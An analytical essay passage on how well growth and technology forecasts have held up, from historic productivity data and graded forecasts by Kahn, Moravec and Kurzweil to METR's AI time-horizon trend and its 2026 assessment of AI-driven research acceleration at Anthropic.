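The best economic data cover the period in which the acceleration seems to have stopped. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon found that output per hour of work in the United States rose 2.8% a year between 1920 and 1970, but only 1.6% a year between 1970 and 2014. Growth in total factor productivity slowed even more, from 1.9% a year before 1970 to 0.4% in the decade after 2004. Growth had picked up temporarily between 1994 and 2004, when businesses adopted computers and the internet.

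Gordon thinks the century after 1870 was exceptional because so many basic improvements came together, including electricity, running water, the internal combustion engine and modern medicine. Many of these changes can happen only once, as when a house first gets running water. He also uses this history to predict slow growth, but Popper's argument counts equally against forecasts that assume few important discoveries.

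The slowdown extends beyond the United States. Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues, in *Why Is Productivity Slowing Down?* (2024), found that annual growth in output per hour in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States was 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points lower after 2005 than in the decade before. They found no single cause. Mismeasurement, weaker investment per worker, slower growth in trade and a slower movement of resources towards the most productive firms each explain part of the fall.

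Several of these causes have little to do with invention, so the slowdown doesn't prove that technology is improving more slowly. It is stronger evidence against forecasts based on world output, because those cover the whole economy, including trade and investment. On the simplest hyperbola, the growth rate is $1/(t^*-t)$, where $t^*$ is the year output becomes infinite. If that year were 2047, the economy would be growing by about 5% a year in 2026 and 10% a year by 2037. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year. Forecasters can still claim that growth will return to the curve, but they need to explain both why it left and why it will return.

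### What a few data points can establish

Even poor ancient data support some conclusions. If the estimate for 10,000 BC is wrong by a factor of two, the average growth rate over the next ten thousand years changes by only 0.007 percentage points. No plausible error could bring growth in that period close to the modern rate, since even 1% a year would turn four million people into more than the Earth could hold within a thousand years. The economic growth rate has therefore risen enormously at least once, and it is a mistake to treat recent rates as a law of nature.

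The data cannot show whether growth sped up smoothly or in steps. Researchers filled many of the gaps by assuming steady growth between a few better-known dates, so a series with twenty estimates contains fewer than twenty independent pieces of evidence. Roodman's account and Hanson's differ on what happened between those dates. More careful statistics won't help much, because the missing information was never recorded, though archaeologists may be able to supply some of it.

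Knowing the mechanism behind a trend gives forecasters something to check besides the curve. In 1960 von Foerster's equation fitted two thousand years of population data. But families had been getting smaller in France since before 1800, and in most other rich countries since the late nineteenth century, despite a temporary baby boom after the Second World War. Anyone who thought population growth depended on higher incomes leading to more births had reason to doubt the equation's forecast, even though the population totals were still consistent with it.

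The same mechanism now suggests slower growth. Women in most countries have too few children to keep the population from eventually shrinking. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones showed that knowledge and living standards level off if population keeps falling and only people produce ideas. Growth could accelerate again if something other than population growth, perhaps machines, turned higher output into more research. A forecast of acceleration would then depend on how well machines can replace researchers, which we can't infer from Bronze Age population figures.

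## How published technology forecasts turned out

People who run backtests already know roughly how technology developed, which can influence the methods and records they choose. Forecasters who published predictions decades ago did not have that knowledge. Many also predicted things that do not appear in cost records, such as inventions that did not exist yet.

### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

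In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn, a military strategist turned futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002), eight experts from industry and universities graded the list. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016), each expert gave a forecast a 1 if it was remarkable and had come true, a 2 if it was good and had come true, a 3 if it might still happen, and a 4 or 5 if it was a mistake. About 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

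This standard was strict enough that one judge could make a forecast fail. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, its average was 2.125 and it failed, although almost all the judges thought it had come true.

Forecasts about computers and communications did much better, with about 80% correct. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. Of the four worst, two were about human hibernation, one was about cheap missile defence, and one was about using nuclear explosives for jobs such as digging and mining. American engineers tested nuclear explosives for these jobs, but fallout and public opposition helped to end the programme.

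Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained trends in underlying technologies. Greater capability makes more complex products possible, and lower costs allow more people to experiment. Kahn and Wiener relied on such a trend when they forecast cheap communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", without committing to one method.

The economist John Kay argues that someone extrapolating from past progress in 1966 would have greatly overestimated later progress in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles, and underestimated it only in electronics. Transport had been improving for much longer than electronic computers had, so in this case the age of a trend was a poor guide to whether it would continue.

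Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation was very likely before 2000, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred forecasts to come true. By comparison, when untrained people say they are 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions, they are right 70% to 80% of the time.

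They also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities and gave them even odds, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between about 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the main hundred innovations more than 83%. They may have meant only that 90 to 95 of the innovations had a good chance, say 65% or more, but even at 65%, about 65 of the hundred should have come true.

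### Method and time horizon

The Tauri Group, a consulting firm, reviewed a wider range of past forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Carie Mullins reported on this work in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), Mullins found that quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than opinion did. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that only two of the nine forecast attributes they tested, method and time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones.

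This supports extrapolation, but forecasters choose quantitative methods mostly when they have data, which usually means the technology already exists. Someone predicting human hibernation, for example, has no performance curve to extend. Quantitative forecasts may therefore have been more accurate partly because their subjects were easier to predict.

Fye and colleagues also found that predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early. If the researchers counted only events that had eventually happened, they left out the most overdue predictions, so this finding may not contradict the common view that futurists are too optimistic. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, and the researchers could not explain this from their data.

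### Experts against cost models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts from experts and from formulas with costs in 2019. The experts had given a central estimate and a range of possible future costs in structured surveys called elicitations. For the formula-based forecasts, the researchers applied four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws to the data available at various past dates. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore and offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolyser.

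Each range ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so about nine in ten should have contained the real cost. The formulas' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. A wider range is more likely to contain the real cost, and in forecasts for 2030 the formulas' ranges were generally wider than the experts'. But the formulas' central estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies, so wider ranges don't fully explain why the formulas did better. The formulas also had an advantage because the researchers ran them after the fact, whereas the experts had made real predictions.

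According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, both approaches overestimated 2019 costs for five of the six technologies. This is weak evidence of a general bias. If a central estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five of six independent estimates will be too high about 11% of the time. These six estimates were also not independent, because the same climate policies supported most of the technologies. The researchers warn against generalising from so few technologies over ten years or less.

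Experts made similar errors in other energy surveys. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that solar power already cost less in 2019 than the lowest values experts had given for 2030. In *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, 163 specialists expected wind power to become 24% to 30% cheaper by 2030. Costs then fell so quickly that a second group, surveyed five years later, expected costs in 2050 to be half what the first group had predicted (*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, 2021). Wind costs had also fallen faster than their long-term trend, according to Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions*, so extrapolating that trend would have missed some of the fall too.

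Experts may also fear looking foolish. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that costs will fall 80% in ten years, even though solar costs have fallen that fast. If he is right, experts may adjust their public forecasts towards what colleagues will accept, and surveys will then understate how much change experts privately expect.

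### Expecting a trend to stop

In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 244 GW by 2030. Capacity passed that figure in 2016 and exceeded 2,000 GW by the end of 2024. In his post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander ranks official solar projections second in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", because new editions kept projecting that installations would level off, but installations kept growing.

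If someone in 2009 had instead assumed that capacity would keep growing by 40% a year, roughly its pace during the previous decade, they would have forecast about 3,600 GW for the end of 2024, about 60% too high. A straight line between the IEA's two figures gives about 180 GW, less than a tenth of the real total. The exponential forecast was much closer over those fifteen years, but its error will grow if growth keeps slowing.

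The IEA's main projection in 2009 showed what would happen if governments adopted no new policies. Governments adopted many, which excuses part of the error. But Way and colleagues argue that energy models in general have systematically underestimated how fast people would install renewables.

Alexander ranks the United Nations' projections of birth rates third, though they concern a social trend rather than a technological one. In many countries where births were falling steadily, the UN predicted that the fall would soon level off. For several editions, it assumed that fertility everywhere would eventually move towards 1.85 children per woman. South Korea's rate was already well below that when it fell further, to 0.72 in 2023. It has since risen slightly, so the fall may have levelled off, but at a far lower rate than the UN had expected.

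Forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States erred in the opposite direction, because they expected progress that never came. Farmer and Lafond report that these forecasts were about three times too low, an estimate they take from Cooper's *The economics of nuclear reactors* (2009). An extract from Cooper's work in WISE International's *The vexing history of nuclear reactor costs* reports that reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice their original estimates, and that later ones overran by more. Companies ordered more than 200 reactors but completed only about half.

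Cooper is a critic of nuclear power, and WISE International campaigns against it, but the overrun figures come from official data. Later forecasters did not become cautious after these overruns. Cooper found that when interest in nuclear power revived in the 2000s, the first cost projections were only about a third of what one would expect from the costs of reactors finished in the 1990s.

The solar forecasters were too pessimistic about technology because they expected rapid growth in capacity to stop, while the nuclear forecasters were too optimistic because they expected costs to stop rising. In both cases, extending the past trend would have been more accurate than the specialists' forecasts.

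### Moravec's cheap brains

Moravec's forecast in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) depends on both a price trend and a threshold. To calculate the threshold, he began with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that it detects edges or motion at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives a threshold of 100 million MIPS.

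Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could use about that fraction of his brain's power for chess. This is a weak check because nobody had measured the fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

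Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. He then extended the price trend and predicted that sufficiently powerful computers would reach that price in the 2020s. By 2009 he thought cost reductions had slowed, and he expected it to take another 20 or 30 years to close the gap. Grace (2015) knew of no evidence for that slowdown. By her figures, computing cost about $3 for a billion calculations a second, compared with about $1 on Moravec's original curve. At the rate of improvement she had measured, that threefold gap equals about two years of progress.

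In 2020 Nvidia released a graphics card with a list price of $699 that could do about 30 trillion calculations a second. By the conversion Grace used, that equals 100 million MIPS, so Moravec's first forecast was right and his revision was less accurate. But he had counted the speed of ordinary computers, and an ordinary processor at a similar price reaches only about a million MIPS, a hundredth of his target. A grader could therefore mark the 1998 forecast as correct or as far too optimistic, depending on which chip they count.

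Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is much more doubtful than his price trend. Grace lists alternatives ranging from Kurzweil's 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second to 10<sup>25</sup> for a simulation that includes the brain's chemistry. The highest is more than 300 billion times Moravec's. If computing gets ten times cheaper every four years, as Grace estimated, closing that gap would take 46 years. At the slower rate that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured for graphics processors, it would take about 95 years. Nobody yet knows whether hardware matching the brain costs $700 or will remain unaffordable for decades.

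### Kurzweil's report cards

Kurzweil published many dated predictions, and graders disagree widely about how accurate they were. The futurist Andy Hines reports on his blog, Hinesight, that Kurzweil rated 78% of his own predictions exactly right and 3% wrong. Hines had also reviewed predictions by himself, his colleagues and the futurist Edward Cornish, and found about 67% of them accurate.

Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. They judged around half of the predictions for 2009 to be true or partly true, but only about a quarter of those for 2019, and they marked more than half of the 2019 set as plainly false. The volunteers had less reason than Kurzweil to grade generously. Their results fit the finding that accuracy falls with the time horizon, although the later predictions were also bolder.

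One of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 was that a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars would perform 20 million billion calculations a second. The graphics cards that money could buy in 2019 were at least thirty times slower, even at low precision. He had assumed that computing power per dollar would keep doubling every year, but it did not.

### Problems with scoring

Many forecasts are worded so vaguely that they are easy to count as correct. Kahn and Wiener's "pervasive business use of computers" doesn't specify how many businesses or what kind of use. Albright's judges disagreed most about loosely worded items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Mullins warns against forecasts without dates, measures and testable events. A precise forecast, such as Kurzweil's for the price of computing, is easier to prove wrong, so a simple count of correct forecasts favors vague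 ones.

A hit rate also means little unless we know how likely the predictions seemed at the time. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought each of the hundred innovations was, and Muehlhauser notes that this makes it hard to know which ones were surprising. Satellites were already relaying television across oceans by then, so direct broadcasts to homes were a fairly small advance. A forecaster who got 30% of surprising predictions right might be more useful than one who got 90% right by predicting only such small advances.

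Survivorship also distorts the sample. Researchers can grade only forecasts that somebody preserved, and people tend to preserve the famous ones. Meng and colleagues, like the researchers who ran backtests, could include only technologies with cost records. Critics also select their examples. Alexander listed only trends that continued past the point where forecasters had expected them to level off. Someone who correctly predicted in 1965 that aircraft would soon stop getting faster is unlikely to appear on anybody's list. Albright at least graded a complete list that the forecasters had fixed in advance.

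Hindsight is harder to remove, because a judge who knows about the internet may read it into a sentence about worldwide communication written in 1967. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a newer method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each unit must be customised, and researchers convert those ratings into a likely rate of cost reduction. When the method's developers tested it on wind and solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. This is promising, since experts may be better at judging a design than at predicting its price. But the experts rated solar modules after the modules had become cheap, which may have made the design seem simpler.

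### Rates, dates, inventions and social effects

Forecasts of rates have the best record, at least for technologies already made in large numbers. Formulas based on past rates predicted energy costs better than experts did, and Moravec's price curve was within a factor of three after 17 years. Some of the worst errors came from forecasters who expected a rate to change. Kurzweil made the opposite mistake in his price forecast by assuming that a fast rate would continue or increase.

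Dates are harder because the forecaster needs both a rate and a threshold. If a product needs ten times as much improvement as the forecaster thinks, the delay depends on how fast the technology improves:

| Fall in cost | Delay if the product needs another tenfold improvement |
|---|---|
| Half every year | 3.3 years |
| Half every 2.5 years | 8.3 years |
| 10% a year | 22 years |
| 3% a year | 76 years |

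The rapid improvement of computers may partly explain why forecasts about them did so well. Kahn and Wiener could badly underestimate how much computing an application needed, and it could still arrive before 2000. If they had made the same mistake about an application of a slowly improving technology, it would have arrived well into the next century.

Predictions of specific inventions have been less accurate, except when the invention was a new use for something that was already getting cheaper. Human hibernation, forecast in 1967, required a biological discovery that no trend at the time pointed to, and hibernation has still not been achieved.

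Forecasts of social effects are the hardest to grade, and few people have tried to grade them systematically. Kay notes that automated grocery stores, another Hudson Institute forecast, are technically feasible but people do not want them. Kahn and Wiener also described a future America in which people worked only about 1,100 hours a year. By 2000 the country was rich enough for many people to work far less than their grandparents had, but the average worker still worked more than 1,800 hours.

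## AI progress as a current test

Several people are extrapolating AI progress from the same few charts and reaching very different conclusions, and the dates of some of their forecasts have already passed. The best-known chart comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. It shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

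### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, that take them anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. An AI model then attempts the same tasks, and researchers estimate how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. As Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the time horizon is the human task length at which that chance reaches a chosen threshold, usually 50%. The fitted curve has the form

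$$P = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $P$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ the time the task takes people, $h$ the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ a number that sets how steeply success falls. If $h$ is 12 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task but needs tasks as short as seven minutes to succeed 99% of the time.

A model's time horizon measures how long tasks take people, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in minutes. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. People failed if they gave up, answered wrongly or ran out of time after eight hours, but the models had no time limit.

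METR estimates the trend by taking the models that led the field when they came out and fitting a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons against release date. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### One year of the trend

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. METR puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 60 minutes. At the 207-day doubling time in METR's 2025 paper, the horizon should have reached $60 \times 2^{346/207}$, or about 190 minutes, by the second release. METR measured 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, nearly four times as long.

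METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. The new tasks explain little of the forecast's error, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose only from 56 to 60 minutes on them, and the largest rise for any model was 55%. In March 2026, METR also corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 already includes this correction. Lowering Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate by that much too would lower the forecast and make its error larger.

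The measurements are very uncertain, though. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon, and the forecast of 3.2 hours falls below it. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 106 minutes, the top of its own interval, the forecast rises to 5.6 hours, just inside the interval for Opus 4.6. The trend was probably too slow, by an unknown amount.

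A forecaster could have chosen a faster rate at the start. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an online post, METR's original paper mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, based on only six models.

| Doubling time | Forecast for 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| 207 days, from models since 2019 | 3.2 hours |
| Five months, slow end of the 2024 estimate | 4.8 hours |
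| Three months, fast end of the 2024 estimate | 14 hours |
| METR's measurement | 12 hours |

Older data improved the forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's backtests, but in this case the longer record gave less accurate forecasts. METR's later estimates also suggest acceleration in the strict sense, with a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

Part of that acceleration may come from measuring task difficulty in human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task equally harder for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder, so raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed that range mostly in 2024, which would have made their progress look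 faster than it was. But the rise from 60 minutes to 12 hours lies outside that range, so this can't explain why the one-year forecast was too low.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times and for people's failed attempts. Horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that doubles every horizon leaves the growth rate unchanged. The check could not rule out that more skilled people had worked on the harder tasks, which would change the doubling time.

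### Running out of tasks

METR also has few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models improved during 2025. In the newer set, 31 tasks take people at least eight hours, but METR has measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

By early 2026 the best models could do most of these tasks, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the set nearly saturated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major model.

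This makes forecasts hard to score. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of it being below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above about 40. Opus 4.6 reached half her median within a month, and Mythos then passed 15 hours. Her forecast was clearly not too high, but we can't tell whether it was too low because the Mythos measurement is only a lower bound. In an informal poll, METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and 29% that it would pass 32. They also saw a substantial chance that METR would no longer be able to report a comparable number.

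### An S-curve fitted to the same data

In early 2026 a team from the Wharton School argued that METR's data did not support exponential growth. METR had reported that S-curves fitted to its data would not reach their inflection point, where growth begins to slow in absolute terms, until far in the future. The Wharton researchers fitted an S-curve to newer data and found that the inflection point had already passed. If progress follows a logistic curve, less improvement then remains than has already happened.

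One team built a model that splits AI ability into the basic abilities of a language model and the gains from training it to reason step by step. Each part improves at its own rate. If companies exhaust one source of gains after another, total progress can look exponential while each part is levelling off. The team concluded that an inflection was likely soon.

Alexander ranks this paper first in his list of S-curves that forecasters announced too early. Astral Codex Ten includes a version of the team's chart on which the next model released is far above the curve. Alexander argues that anyone who claims the trend will stop short of some worrying level must either model what causes the trend or explain why they reject Lindy's law as a default.

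The Wharton researchers wrote that they aimed only to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth were, not to produce a rigorous forecast. That is a fair defence of the fitted curve, but not of their expectation of an inflection in the near future, which the models released since then have made less plausible.

Their point about fragility holds up better. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), the statistician Jonas Moss fitted several curves to METR's results, including a steady exponential, an accelerating curve and one that levels off. They matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The noise in METR's data makes an S-curve's ceiling even harder to see than usual. The new models' results ruled out one S-curve with an early ceiling, but they are compatible with another whose ceiling is ten times higher.

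*METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect AI progress to slow that does not depend on fitting a curve. Companies were raising their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, much faster than their total spending on computing. They cannot do so for long once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of the total, so the post predicted that growth in this spending, about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027. People can test this prediction by following the companies' spending, even if METR runs out of tasks for testing models.

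### Benchmarks and real work

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, objects that METR's usual chart counts a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds only half the time. Jobs such as accounting require higher reliability. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter (about four hours for Mythos). If $\beta$ stays the same, though, the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon, so the stricter standard only delays the date when models are forecast to reach a given horizon.

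*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, makes a more damaging comparison, using figures OpenAI and Google have published on how often AI agents complete internal research tasks. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The kind of estimates forecasters derive from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

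Those estimates are inferred by a rule of thumb from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. In METR's sample, each doubling of the 80% horizon went with a five-point rise in the index. The rule may fail for newer models, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Even so, the four hours METR measured for Mythos is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

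Some gap was to be expected, because METR timed people with general programming skills, and an expert who already knows a company's software may be up to ten times faster. Benchmark tasks also have clear instructions and a definite test of success. If the gap stayed at 33-fold and the horizon doubled every four months, forecasts based on METR's chart would only be about 20 months too early. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

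OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for two groups of longer tasks, which allow a rough check. The table's figures come from treating the groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fitting METR's type of curve through both success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
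| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones ($\beta$ fell from 1.0 to 0.66). Naam's criticism is therefore strong for work that needs reliability, but much weaker for work where someone can check the result and try again. The implied horizons lie outside the range of the two groups, so they are approximate, although 17 minutes is close to the figure Naam calculated.

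The kind of task affects success as much as its length does. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models. Researchers may also have assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, in which case the success rates understate the agents' progress.

METR has tried to include messier work. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review account of the update, some abilities were still improving exponentially on a set of tasks that included much longer ones,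 but models did worse when the work required judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and warned that it might not extend to others. Forecasters who extend METR's trend to all intellectual work therefore have little evidence that it applies there. The poor results on judgment do not show that models will stay poor at it, because a single measurement cannot show how fast they are improving.

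### Which score marks which ability?

According to the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of AI, even a perfect forecast of the trend would not tell us when AI will gain a particular ability, because nobody knows which score corresponds to which ability. Moravec had the same difficulty when he tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive from the price of computing.

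Here too, choosing the wrong threshold changes the forecast date less when progress is fast. Starting from 16 hours and doubling every four months, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in about 14 months and ten working years in about 41 months. A forecaster who does not know which horizon an AI needs to do research would therefore be uncertain about the date by a little over two years. At the original seven-month doubling time, the uncertainty would be about four years. But if research depends on judgment that task length does not capture, no horizon would be long enough, and forecasters cannot use the chart to predict a date.

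Gregory Lewis objects more broadly in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that benchmarks have no scale with equal steps. On a thermometer, an extra degree always means the same amount of extra heat, but a small rise in a benchmark score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Lewis concludes that these scores cannot show whether AI itself is improving exponentially or slowing down.

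Lewis is right that "AI capability" has no natural unit, just as economists have none for ideas. A time horizon at least has a practical meaning, because people already plan and pay for work by the hour. If someone forecasts that models will complete programming tasks of a certain length, people can check the forecast even if they disagree about what intelligence is. Lewis's objection is stronger against an index such as Epoch's, whose points have no meaning outside the index.

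### Computing power behind the trend

Whether the trend continues depends partly on inputs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown by four or five times a year since 2010. AI companies have also hired many more researchers. As with Moore's law, a steady trend in output has come with a steep rise in inputs.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker assumed that more computing power improves AI both directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, by letting researchers run the experiments that lead to better methods. Because computing power and time horizons had both grown at steady rates, they inferred that the two growth rates were proportional. On this model, if computing power doubled each year instead of quadrupling, the doubling time for time horizons would lengthen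 from four months to eight.

They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing, in which growth slows. In their model, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 80% success seven years later than it would if the trend simply continued. This is a much better argument for a slowdown than fitting an S-curve, because anyone can check whether spending and construction are slowing. But the researchers deliberately left out the possibility that AI systems could improve AI methods fast enough to make up for slower growth in computing. If AI does a large share of the research, the old relationship between computing power and progress may no longer hold.

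### AI speeding up its own development

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that its models had not yet reached a threshold it had set, at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company invited METR to examine the claim. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors.) METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers.

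METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which included three unreleased models. That index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

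METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

That would be the first substantial evidence about how much an improving technology adds to its own research effort, which is the unmeasured quantity in the idea production function. But outsiders cannot check most of it. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

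The public figures also depend on how researchers analyse the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different analytical choices, and that the acceleration was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, which a company can do without the whole field speeding up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR acknowledged Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

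Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures. Those using its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR rightly treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are much better, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

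A 12-fold gain for individuals is also compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, all the work together takes about half as long. As in Thorstad's argument about slow steps, even if AI did that 55% instantly, the company would be only 2.2 times as fast as without AI. Progress would accelerate further only if AI took over more of the remaining work, such as choosing which experiments to run. OpenAI likewise reports that people are still central to its research.

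METR saw no evidence that shortages of computing power, data or new methods would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this view, which had changed several times during the study.

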